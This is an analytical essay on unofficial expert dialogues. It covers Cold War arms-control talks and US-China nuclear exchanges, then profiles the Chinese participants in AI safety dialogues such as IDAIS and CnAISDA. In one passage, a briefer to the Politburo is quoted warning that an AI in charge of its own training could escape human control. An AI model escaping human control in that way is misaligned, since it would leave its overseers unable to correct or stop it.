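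**Departure from the official line** is the most obvious sign. A participant who contradicts the government is probably speaking from knowledge or conviction. But a government can approve a small departure to protect a larger secret. The physicians admitted that workers at Aramil had kept no record of the sterilising pressure and had moved raw and treated bone meal in the same wheelbarrows. Lederberg thought such failures must be very embarrassing for the Soviet authorities. They were, but exposure of an illegal weapons programme would have been far more embarrassing, and illegal meat sales had been part of the official explanation since 1980. The no-first-use disclosure of 2008 raises a similar doubt, because it also reassured the Americans.

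Agreement with the official line, however, does not show that a speaker is insincere. If a listener thinks that 80 per cent of a country's experts sincerely support a policy and the other 20 per cent would defend it on instruction, the listener should expect all of them to defend it, so hearing one do so leaves the chance that this expert is sincere at 80 per cent. Official positions are also sometimes true. In 1927 infected sausage apparently killed 27 people in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl, and an honest doctor asked about that outbreak would have blamed infected meat, as Burgasov did for Sverdlovsk.

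**Harm to the speaker** can separate honest statements from convenient ones, if the harm would deter a liar. Sakharov's 1968 essay met this condition, because he lost his post over it. Foreigners usually find the harm harder to see. A remark that sounds dangerous may have been authorised, and a participant who did take a risk may simply be absent from the next meeting. A statement can also harm someone other than the speaker. Yeltsin's 1992 admission broke with years of official denial, but it mainly damaged the Soviet military and the KGB, and it helped him win the trust of Western leaders. The tissue samples and the map were better reasons to believe him than his candour.

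**Disagreement within a delegation** suggests that nobody has imposed a single script, although delegates can stage an argument. Unintended contradictions are more revealing. In August 1986 the physicians told Meselson that no two victims had come from the same household, but in October Nikiforov thought that perhaps ten families had had more than one case. People who live together usually eat the same meat. If 1,000 people in households of three had eaten infected meat, and 79 had fallen ill at random, about six households would have had more than one case. The August figure counted against the official explanation of infected meat, and the October one fitted it better. But two honest doctors could have remembered a seven-year-old epidemic differently, so the contradiction was mainly a reason to ask for the case records.

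**Consistency over many years** is a weaker test of honesty than it looks. The meat explanation hardly changed between 1980 and 1988, and Lederberg counted its internal consistency in its favour. But a government can easily repeat a prepared text, and honest people change their minds when they learn something new, as Meselson did. The test works better when a person speaks about matters that no official text covers, or keeps to a view after the official line changes. Foreign participants also need a record of what the person said before. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) describes a Pugwash confidentiality rule much like Chatham House's, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold a participant to an earlier statement.

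**Physical and documentary checks** are the strongest because their value does not depend on the speaker's honesty. Seismometers could record a Soviet nuclear test whatever the delegates said about it. But a state can block access to the evidence, as the Soviet government did by refusing visits to Sverdlovsk. That refusal was only modest evidence of guilt, since the authorities might have kept foreigners out of a closed military city anyway.

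Genuine documents can also support a false story. Meselson's 1988 report reproduced a leaflet that a Sverdlovsk health office had printed on 18 April 1979, warning people not to buy meat from private sellers. The leaflet showed that the meat explanation dated from the outbreak and was not invented later for foreigners. But local doctors would have printed the same leaflet if the military had misled them.

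Checks of this kind also work better on past events than on promises, whether about AI or warheads. Even for past events, they may settle only part of the question. Meselson and colleagues could show where the spores had come from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with them. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount consistent with defensive research, which the convention allowed. American intelligence had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, and a veteran of the American weapons programme said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The wind records could not settle that dispute. Alibekov, who had helped to run the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

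## What each side gained

Western scientists and governments kept going to these meetings for decades, even though a denial from speakers chosen by a state is worth almost nothing as evidence. They wanted other things besides candour. The Soviet and Chinese states had their own reasons for sending people, and the participants' reasons did not always match the state's.

| | Information and technical concepts | Legitimacy and influence | Personal benefits | Main costs |
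|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western participants | First-hand knowledge of closed institutions | Sometimes a hearing in their own capital | Standing as experts, access to senior people | Accusations of disloyalty, mistakes such as those over Sverdlovsk |
| Western governments | Glimpses of debates that never reached the press | A cheap place to explain policies and try out ideas | None | Money, security risks, misplaced trust |
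| Soviet and Chinese participants | Foreign methods and arguments | A reason for leaders to consult them | Travel, training, friends abroad | Surveillance, paperwork, the risk of losing a post |
| Soviet and Chinese states | Explanations of American policy, trained specialists | A peaceable image, access to foreign elites | None | Disclosures, and experts who came home with doubts |

The personal benefits matter partly because they can bias participants' accounts of the talks. Foreign travel was a privilege that the Soviet and Chinese states could withdraw, so it both rewarded participants and kept them in line. Western participants gained access to senior officials. General Yao recalls, in the volume that Roberts edited, that the Chinese organiser of the Beijing nuclear talks arranged for the Americans to meet senior generals and a vice foreign minister. Few American academics could have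 got those meetings by themselves, and anyone whose reputation rests on such access has a reason to call the talks worthwhile.

### Peace propaganda and the NATO missiles

Moscow wanted propaganda from its scientists' foreign contacts. Topchiev had recommended the 1960 Pugwash conference to the Party as politically advantageous, and the delegates carried instructions to promote Soviet policy. Pugwash could also lend them respectability. In the 1960s its annual conferences began to open with messages of support from heads of state. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash probably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy. But they find it far from clear what the well-documented Soviet efforts to steer Western debates about peace achieved.

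The fiercest dispute about such efforts concerns nuclear missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless negotiations with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, which had no Western counterpart. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the American deployment and could appeal directly to West German voters, while NATO governments had no similar way to put pressure on the Soviet leadership.

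The American historian Jeffrey Herf took this campaign very seriously. Herf (1983) complained that the protest movements and a growing number of German Social Democrats were attacking the basic premises of the Western alliance, including the belief that there was a Soviet threat. The review essay *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* calls his 1991 book *War by Other Means* the foundational work on the subject. Powerbase's wiki entry *Jeffrey Herf* summarises the book as arguing that Soviet propaganda motivated many left-wing organisations in West Germany, and that Chancellor Helmut Kohl won an important victory over Moscow by deploying the missiles. Gerhard Wettig, a specialist in Soviet foreign policy, later found evidence in Soviet archives that the Party had given precise instructions to the German Peace Union, a group close to the West German Communists.

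Nehring and Ziemann (2012), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, accept Wettig's documents but not his conclusion that Moscow directed the movement. Instructions show what Soviet officials wanted, and the officials running a campaign had good reason to tell their superiors that it was working. The protests also had older roots. Residents of a conservative farming area occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor in the mid-1970s, and a Protestant group called Living Without Armaments launched a public appeal in 1978, the year before NATO's decision. In October 1981, about 300,000 people attended a demonstration in Bonn supported by almost 700 groups, only a minority of which had ties to the Communist Party.

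Many non-communist activists knew which of their partners were communists and worked with them anyway, but they did not all follow the Soviet line. In May 1983 Petra Kelly and other Green members of parliament unfurled banners in East Berlin calling for disarmament in both East and West, a protest that Moscow is very unlikely to have ordered. The police sent them back across the border. Nehring and Ziemann concede that communists had much more influence in the British peace movement than in the West German one.

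Moscow didn't get what it wanted. Kohl's Christian Democrats comfortably won the election of March 1983, when the protests were near their height, and the missiles began to arrive that autumn. Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, notes that Kohl counted this among his greatest political successes. The campaign may still have had some effect. The Social Democrats, whose own chancellor had promoted NATO's decision, turned against it, and Soviet support may have made the protests somewhat larger or better organised. But the movement had enough causes of its own that it would probably have existed anyway.

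This dispute is about mass protest and has little bearing on the scientists. Pugwash met in private, and the Committee of Soviet Scientists focused mainly on Reagan's missile defence programme. Von Hippel judged that the committee's book had a negligible direct effect on American opinion. Propaganda also harmed the Soviet delegates, because it gave hostile senators their best material and made listeners like Brennan wary of everything else the delegates said. On missile defence, the contacts probably changed Soviet thinking more than they changed Western opinion.

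### A shared glossary and a ban on nuclear tests

The clearest gain from the meetings between CISAC and its Chinese counterpart, CSGAC, was technical understanding. In 2006 the two groups began to compile a glossary of nuclear terms in English and Chinese, which they published in Washington and Beijing two years later. The glossary did not settle the vocabulary even inside China, so Americans who agreed on a definition with Chinese physicists had not necessarily agreed on it with the officers who would fire the missiles. Li explains that the weapons scientists used *weishe* to mean "deterrence", while the military used it to mean "coercion", and that the missile force never fully accepted the glossary.

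It is harder to tell whether the meetings changed what China wanted. The best test case is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguishes learning from adaptation, either of which can lead a government to sign a treaty. A government learns when its goals change, for example because its leaders decide that an arms race would endanger them even if they kept up. It adapts when it finds new tactics for pursuing the same goals.

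Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, lasted from 1994 to 1996. China kept testing during the talks, exploded its last announced device on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September. By then it had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The ban therefore prevented China from using further tests to narrow the American lead in experience.

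The dates suggest that China adapted to a test ban it expected. Zhu Guangya and his colleagues had expected the Americans to press for a complete ban since the 1980s, and the talks with CISAC helped them judge what was coming. Weapons designers with such a warning can carry out their most important tests before their government signs. An article by Johnston from the same period also treated China's arms control preferences as relatively fixed. It estimated that China could make its nuclear force two or three times larger, but China did not use that capacity on a large scale until after 2019.

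But a government that cared only about its weapons might have refused to sign the test ban treaty, as India did. By the summer of 1996 China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing, and most of the world wanted the treaty. Johnston's later work emphasised China's concern for its reputation. This motive fits neither of his two categories well, because leaders who accept a military disadvantage to protect their country's reputation want more than military advantage, but may not have changed their minds about arms races.

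Li, who served on the Chinese delegation to the negotiations, believes that official and unofficial contacts between experts significantly helped to prepare the treaty, but he names no meeting that changed a Chinese position. If China adapted, the contacts mainly supplied information about American plans and how to verify a ban. Learning would mean that they also gave Chinese scientists arguments that restraint would make China safer. Zhu's 1992 warning about arms races shows that at least one powerful insider held that view. The evidence for adaptation is stronger, but some people in the government could have adapted while others learned.

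China has announced no nuclear tests since 1996, as one would expect if its leaders had come to value restraint. But a purely selfish government would also have held back, because a Chinese test would give the United States, which has better laboratories and far more data, an excuse to resume testing. Neither country has ratified the test ban treaty. In early 2026, days after the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed nuclear weapons expired, Washington accused China of having carried out a secret test in 2020. If this is true, the case that China's leaders learned restraint is much weaker. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* discusses what the United States stood to gain by making the accusation at that moment.

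Critics of contact with Chinese weapons scientists pointed to a different harm, espionage. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads. Later that year a Stanford University group replied in *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* that the report contained factual errors and drew unwarranted conclusions. The group included Johnston and Panofsky, who had opened the CISAC talks with China and so had something to defend. American intelligence agencies had concluded that spring that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but that nobody could tell how much it had contributed compared with conferences, publications and China's own research. The value of the exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which the affair ended,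 is disputed for the same reason. According to Li, China would resume them only if the US government formally acknowledged that they had been beneficial.

### The security ministry and China's "peaceful rise"

In the nuclear talks, Americans usually knew that the people they met had ties to the Chinese state. In *Spies and Lies* (Kuo 2023), an interview about his book of the same name, the Australian analyst Alex Joske argues that foreigners in another dialogue did not know whom they were meeting. The China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank, presented itself as reform-minded and close to the leadership, but Joske says a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had run it from the beginning.

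According to Joske, undercover officers at the forum told foreign scholars and diplomats that China would "inevitably" become democratic, and offered to introduce them to reformers in the Party. The American embassy quoted many of these officers in its cables. The forum's figurehead, the senior propaganda official Zheng Bijian, popularised the theory of China's "peaceful rise", according to which the country could become powerful without threatening anyone. Joske thinks the American government adopted its policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order partly in response to contacts with the forum.

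His strongest evidence concerns who controlled the forum. The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise* cites his finding that two magazines and two front groups belonging to the same intelligence bureau had also used the forum's registered address. Ku (2023), in *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, accepts that Chinese intelligence penetrated almost every kind of high-level contact between American elites and China.

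Ku doubts that this changed American policy much. In the early 2000s China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea, and had not yet begun regularly intruding into Japanese-controlled waters around disputed islands. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq and wanted calm relations with Beijing. American officials therefore had their own reasons for believing that China's rise would be peaceful, and some evidence for it. Brown (2022), in *China's greatest enemy*, goes further, recalling Chinese influence campaigns of that decade as chaotic and clumsy. He points out that American and other diplomats objected to the phrase "peaceful rise", which became "peaceful development".

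The slogan's brief official use also makes a carefully planned deception less likely. *The Rise and Descent of “Peaceful Rise”* (Suettinger 2004) dates its introduction to November 2003. China's president and premier both used it in December, other leaders reportedly objected, and by the following April the leadership had set it aside. Spies may have promoted the phrase, but the leaders evidently had no agreed plan to deceive foreigners with it. Glaser and Medeiros treat the episode as an example of a foreign policy idea from outside the central bureaucracy. If Joske is right about the forum, the idea came from much closer to the state than it appeared.

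A slogan can also spread to people who believe it. In 2008 Chinese participants in the nuclear talks cited China's "peaceful rise" as a reason not to build many more weapons. The China Reform Forum did not organise those talks, and the participants may well have meant what they said. Given Joske's findings, foreigners have the most reason for caution when several apparently separate contacts agree, because those contacts may all work for the same bureau. Ku recommends substantially discounting what most Chinese sources say, but thinks the United States should keep meeting them.

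### Five million dollars and 22 meetings

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear talks over 15 years, according to Roberts, or roughly $230,000 for each meeting. Even a one-in-200 chance of preventing a misjudgement that would have cost $1 billion would have justified the total.

The agency ended its support in 2019, and the talks formally ended in March 2020. Roberts gives several reasons. China still refused official talks, and Washington wanted to carry out its threat to stop the unofficial ones. Each round seemed to produce fewer insights, fewer senior Chinese officers came, and the Chinese organisers had trouble getting permission to hold meetings in Beijing. The agency also preferred to spend the money on dialogues with American allies and partners.

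Yao describes American actions that contributed to the same decline. China postponed the 2018 Beijing round because the United States had sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. Chinese participants also found it harder to get American visas, and several were harassed at American airports. This account is compatible with Washington's complaint that senior people no longer came, because American sanctions and border checks gave them reasons to stay away.

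Ending the talks failed as a way of putting pressure on Beijing. The two governments did not hold official nuclear talks until November 2023. The Americans also lost regular contact with Chinese specialists while China was building its new missile silos, though they might not have learned about the silos even with that contact.

Santoro and Gromoll conclude that China "won" on the quantity of information and the United States on its significance. The Americans disclosed much more, but most of it was already available in government publications, and the talks mainly helped the Chinese to interpret it. China publishes far less, so a remark about an internal debate could give Americans information they could not get elsewhere. Santoro and Gromoll call the result a gain for both sides. The Pentagon agency that funded the talks also paid for their review.

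Their verdict leaves out what the United States did with the information. Roberts writes that American policy did not adapt to what the experts had learned. For example, they found that Chinese analysts dismissed the assurance that American missile defences were not aimed at China, because it covered only large attacks. The Chinese worried about the few missiles they would have left after an American strike. Washington did not change its assurances. This made the rare information less useful, although it may still have helped individual officials avoid mistakes. Wheeler seems about right to call the gain in American understanding of China's nuclear plans "modest and slow".

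China also gained a larger and more sophisticated group of experts over 15 years. Its experts had known little about the nuclear relationship when the talks began. The number of American specialists did not grow. Some Americans complained that China had benefited more because its experts had learned to criticise American policy more effectively. The Chinese experts had become better critics, but the Americans had wanted well-informed counterparts, and experts who understand a policy can usually criticise it better.

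Chinese participants also tried to influence the Americans directly, often taking them aside between sessions to warn that Japan was deceiving the United States and might drag it into a war with China. If this was a campaign to weaken the US-Japan alliance, it had little visible success, since the two countries drew closer during those years.

### American ties to government

The American participants were less independent than the word "unofficial" suggests. The State and Defense departments backed the talks, and the Pentagon agency paid for almost all of them. The organisers sent the agency a report on each meeting, and the agency coordinated its research with the agenda so that analysts could develop a topic from one round before the next. Roberts counts among the successes "a few trial balloons" floated by the American side, which let officials get a Chinese reaction to ideas without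 proposing them.

Wheeler studied the talks for a congressionally ordered assessment of China's nuclear weapons programme, to establish what the United States could learn from them. The first scientist from the US weapons laboratories to visit China's nuclear weapons facilities, in 1991, was the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos. Chinese participants who assumed that their remarks would reach the American government were therefore usually right. US security rules also made it difficult for American participants to maintain long professional friendships with Chinese colleagues.

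The Americans were free to disagree with their government even when it funded them. They often disagreed with one another in front of the Chinese. Roberts published criticisms of American policy while working at a centre at Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, and kept his job. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of American policy, held its own workshops with Chinese experts. China had no organisation that could oppose its government's nuclear policy and invite Americans to discuss it.

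In 2019 the Pentagon could end the talks it funded because it was their only important American sponsor. CISAC had started its China dialogue with private foundation money, and its meetings with CSGAC continued.

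## Who the Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues are

Several organisations run unofficial talks on AI separately and invite different people, so no single sponsor could end them all the way the Pentagon ended the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear talks. The best-known series, IDAIS, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its four conveners were the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Chinese scientists thus helped to found IDAIS, whereas an American had proposed the CISAC talks to China. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the IDAIS meetings, takes no money from AI companies.

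### The channels and their guest lists

IDAIS met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Each meeting ended with a joint statement, and the signatures are a partial record of who took part. Four people from Chinese institutions signed at Ditchley Park, 13 in Beijing and 12 in Venice. Four of the 13 in Beijing were from private companies, including the head of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only one of the 12 in Venice had a company post, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, who is also a Tsinghua professor. Executives may find it easier to attend a meeting at home, though two meetings are too few to establish a pattern. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists some of the Shanghai signatories, including a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab,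 and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

Several of the same people also meet in Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee of 14, five of them from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Tse, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab. The document followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Its contributors speak in their individual capacities.

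A second channel deals with AI and national security. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, led by the former diplomat Fu Ying, has long held talks on this with American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of these meetings, so they probably began around 2019. Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI were foreign-policy and military people, with few technical or industry experts. Sun is a fellow at Fu's centre, so the criticism came partly from within one of the host institutions. Retired diplomats and officers may know whom to brief at home, but they can't easily judge a claim about how an AI model behaves.

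A separate Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy has run for years, and its eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists all 16 Chinese and eight American delegates. Two of the Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, were from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Xiao is also deputy director of Fu's centre. Neither delegation included anyone employed by a leading AI developer, and the delegates recommended bringing in AI companies.

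Job titles on such lists can mislead. Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, is listed as a visiting professor, but he used to be the US director of national intelligence. Wang Junjie, a Chinese delegate, is listed as executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that an institute under China's industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is the lead coordinator of that association and more than twenty other organisations.

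Officials take part more openly in the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which began in 2023 and held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. According to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), in the Party-owned Global Times, people from Chinese government departments, local governments and think tanks met the Asia Society and other American organisations, and AI was among the topics. The article names no participants.

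CnAISDA, the association that China presents as its AI safety institute, has its own foreign contacts. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spoke at its launch in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026 it held a closed-door evening in Shanghai for more than 70 people. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the guests included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Because embassy officials attended, the evening was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

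### Five regular participants

Most foreigners who attend several of these dialogues will meet the same few Chinese participants. These participants' publicly listed jobs and appointments show how close they are to the state, but not what they privately believe.

| | Posts | State roles and access | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's AI school and director of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (July 2026); dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Public letter of praise from Xi Jinping in 2024; met Shanghai's Party secretary in July 2025 | Convener of IDAIS; CnAISDA; Singapore 2026 |
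| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (July 2026) | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body of the science ministry | IDAIS since Beijing; CnAISDA; Singapore 2026 |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (June 2025) | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | IDAIS since Beijing; talks with Brookings; public spokesperson for CnAISDA |
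| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (June 2025) | Member of a national committee on AI governance; served on a UN advisory body | First three IDAIS meetings; CnAISDA |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of the search company Baidu | No government post in the published lists | Convener of IDAIS; Singapore 2026 |

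These five look more independent than the Soviet delegates to Pugwash in how they were selected. Nobody had to select Yao and Zhang, because they called the first IDAIS meeting. The conveners did not need the Party to put together a delegation, though the Chinese members presumably still needed permission to travel.

It is much less clear whether anyone approves what they say. No published account describes officials clearing these five people's remarks at AI meetings, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Zhu Guangya's nightly instructions in 1988 stayed secret for more than 20 years, and the AI series began only in 2023.

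Yao has been the bluntest in public about AI risk. At the July 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which has strong political backing, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In July 2026 he named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think as dangers. Xi's letter praised Yao's scientific work, so it shows that Yao has high standing but not that Xi shares his fears.

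Xue is the clearest insider expert of the five. In 2021, the advisory body he chaired published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He has since signed international warnings about losing that control. Because he helped write the official line on human control, he is as hard to judge when he repeats it as General Yao Yunzhu was in the nuclear talks.

Fu spent her career presenting China's positions abroad, and she sometimes still does. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. She announced CnAISDA's launch in the *South China Morning Post* and ended the article by defending open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could be catastrophic. Fu conceded that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued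 that their openness helps people find problems. This is a respectable argument, but it also suits Chinese industry, since many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese. Her making it therefore shows little about whether she was acting as a spokesperson.

Zeng's record is the best evidence of a view that came before the official one. In May 2023 he and other leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has since told the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. The Party leadership gave AI safety its most authoritative endorsement only 14 months after the statement, at the Central Committee meeting known as the Third Plenum. Even then, the official explanation mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and international relations,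 not extinction.

Zhang is the hardest to classify, because his published ties are to industry. He was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a Bengio-led survey of the evidence. He can probably explain what Chinese companies can do, but his listed posts do not show how he would reach China's leadership.

Foreigners who focus on these five could also miss other people who advise China's leaders on AI. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, at a study session on AI. He had signed none of the first three IDAIS statements, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI. Three months after the briefing, he warned a Shanghai audience that an AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Singer and colleagues think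 Xi's speech at the session suggests that the CnAISDA experts may be influencing the leadership. But Zheng's briefing is a more direct explanation for the speech, and he may have reached his conclusions independently of those experts.

### Who pays and who supervises

The five all work at universities or in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but other participants come from bodies with different funders and supervisors.

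| Type of institution | Examples | Money and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua, Peking | State universities under the Ministry of Education; presidents are generally Party officials |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | BAAI has money from the central and Beijing governments; the other two also have state backing |
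| Government think tanks | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), CCID | Under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Private companies | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Stepfun | Investors and customers; regulators require safety assessments |
| Concordia AI | – | A Beijing organisation outside government; works closely with Shanghai AI Lab |

A Chinese professor works at a university headed by a Party official but can usually choose research topics and publish on them. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are also one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, so influence runs in both directions. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), an early guide for organisers, expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs. It warned that this might limit what the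 Chinese participants could say and affect how foreigners interpreted it. The guide saw no American equivalent of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which was both partly governmental and one of the world's leading developers of advanced models.

Experts from the government think tanks have the most direct link to policy. CAICT tests AI models, helps to write technical standards and advises its ministry. A CAICT manager who describes a planned standard to foreigners is probably giving a reliable account of what the ministry is considering, but would find it harder to criticise the plan. CCID's role is less obvious, because it has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support for CnAISDA or be there to speak for industrial development.

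Companies answer to investors as well as regulators. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI to assess their products, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. A company employee may therefore spend most of the working day on a different kind of "safety" from the kind discussed at the dialogues. The most successful companies do not always attend. DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi after the company's breakthrough in January 2025, but nobody on the lists for the first three IDAIS meetings is identified as a DeepSeek employee.

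Concordia AI comes closest to being an independent host on the Chinese side. At the 2025 World AI Conference it ran its own safety forum and co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies with Tsinghua, Oxford and Carnegie, an American think tank. It also wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that Xue and Zhou Bowen spoke at a forum in July 2026 and that Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring risky models. Because so many of its projects involve state institutions, Concordia AI depends on their goodwill, even if it can choose its own topics.

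Much of what foreigners know about these participants comes from people inside the dialogues, as with the nuclear talks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on the Shanghai statement, which Concordia's chief executive had signed. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the 2023 guide, also co-founded the Safe AI Forum. These insiders know the participants well, but they have some reason to describe them as sincere and influential.

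### Can CnAISDA speak for China?

CnAISDA has claimed an official role from the start. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the association was set up with government support and represents "the Chinese side" in talks with AI safety institutes around the world. Xue said much the same when he chaired the launch. Its founding members were Tsinghua, Peking University, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and CCID.

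Outsiders could not confirm the claim at first. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found that CnAISDA's website was only in English, had broken links, and named ten experts but no director. It found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, although the state supervises every member. In June, Singer and colleagues guessed that the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The next month Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the commission, told the World AI Conference that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

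Huo confirmed that the government supports CnAISDA, but did not confirm that CnAISDA can make commitments on the government's behalf. In October 2025, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The British and American institutes tested advanced models themselves, while CnAISDA left testing to its members.

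CnAISDA's origins make it hard to see it as simply a front that the state designed. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for months to become China's safety institute, which officials who only wanted a mouthpiece would not have needed to allow. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a UN audience a slide about a national research network much like an AI safety institute. When CnAISDA appeared, his Beijing institute was not a member, though his employer was and he was one of the listed experts. Singer and colleagues think the coalition spared the government from having to choose a winner.

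CnAISDA's declared purpose is nevertheless to represent China, like that of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Even its name varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the world AI organisation China proposed in July 2025 would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. But in July 2026 CnAISDA was still meeting foreign visitors and describing itself as representing China.

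Speaking in a private capacity is an especially confusing idea here, because people can change roles within weeks. In May 2026 Yao and Xue contributed to the Singapore document as individuals. Two months later both spoke for CnAISDA, which claims to represent China, at its closed-door evening. A foreigner who heard one of them make the same point on both occasions would not know whether it was a scholar's opinion or China's position unless the speaker explained.

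### Limits on who comes and what they say

University staff who join these meetings face the same rules on travel and conferences as other Chinese scholars. AI workers may also face special limits. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that people doing advanced, strategically important AI work at companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters relayed the report in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*, also citing Bloomberg, adds that the authorities list people by strategic value rather than by seniority or employer. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, sees the aim as protecting trade secrets from the United States.

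If the reports are accurate, the authorities are checking what travellers know, much as Soviet officials did with the chemist Nesmeyanov in 1945. An engineer who knows how a company trains its best model would be less likely to attend a meeting in Venice than a professor of public policy, so foreigners would learn more about Chinese policy debates than about Chinese models. Holding meetings in Beijing or Shanghai avoids this problem, but organisers there need the cooperation of Chinese hosts.

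The authorities also have new general powers to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026) describes State Council rules, in force since 15 September 2026, that set out three categories of cases in which officials may do so. One covers people the police have detained for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing a border illegally. These rules are public and apply to everyone, while the reported list of AI workers rests on anonymous sources.

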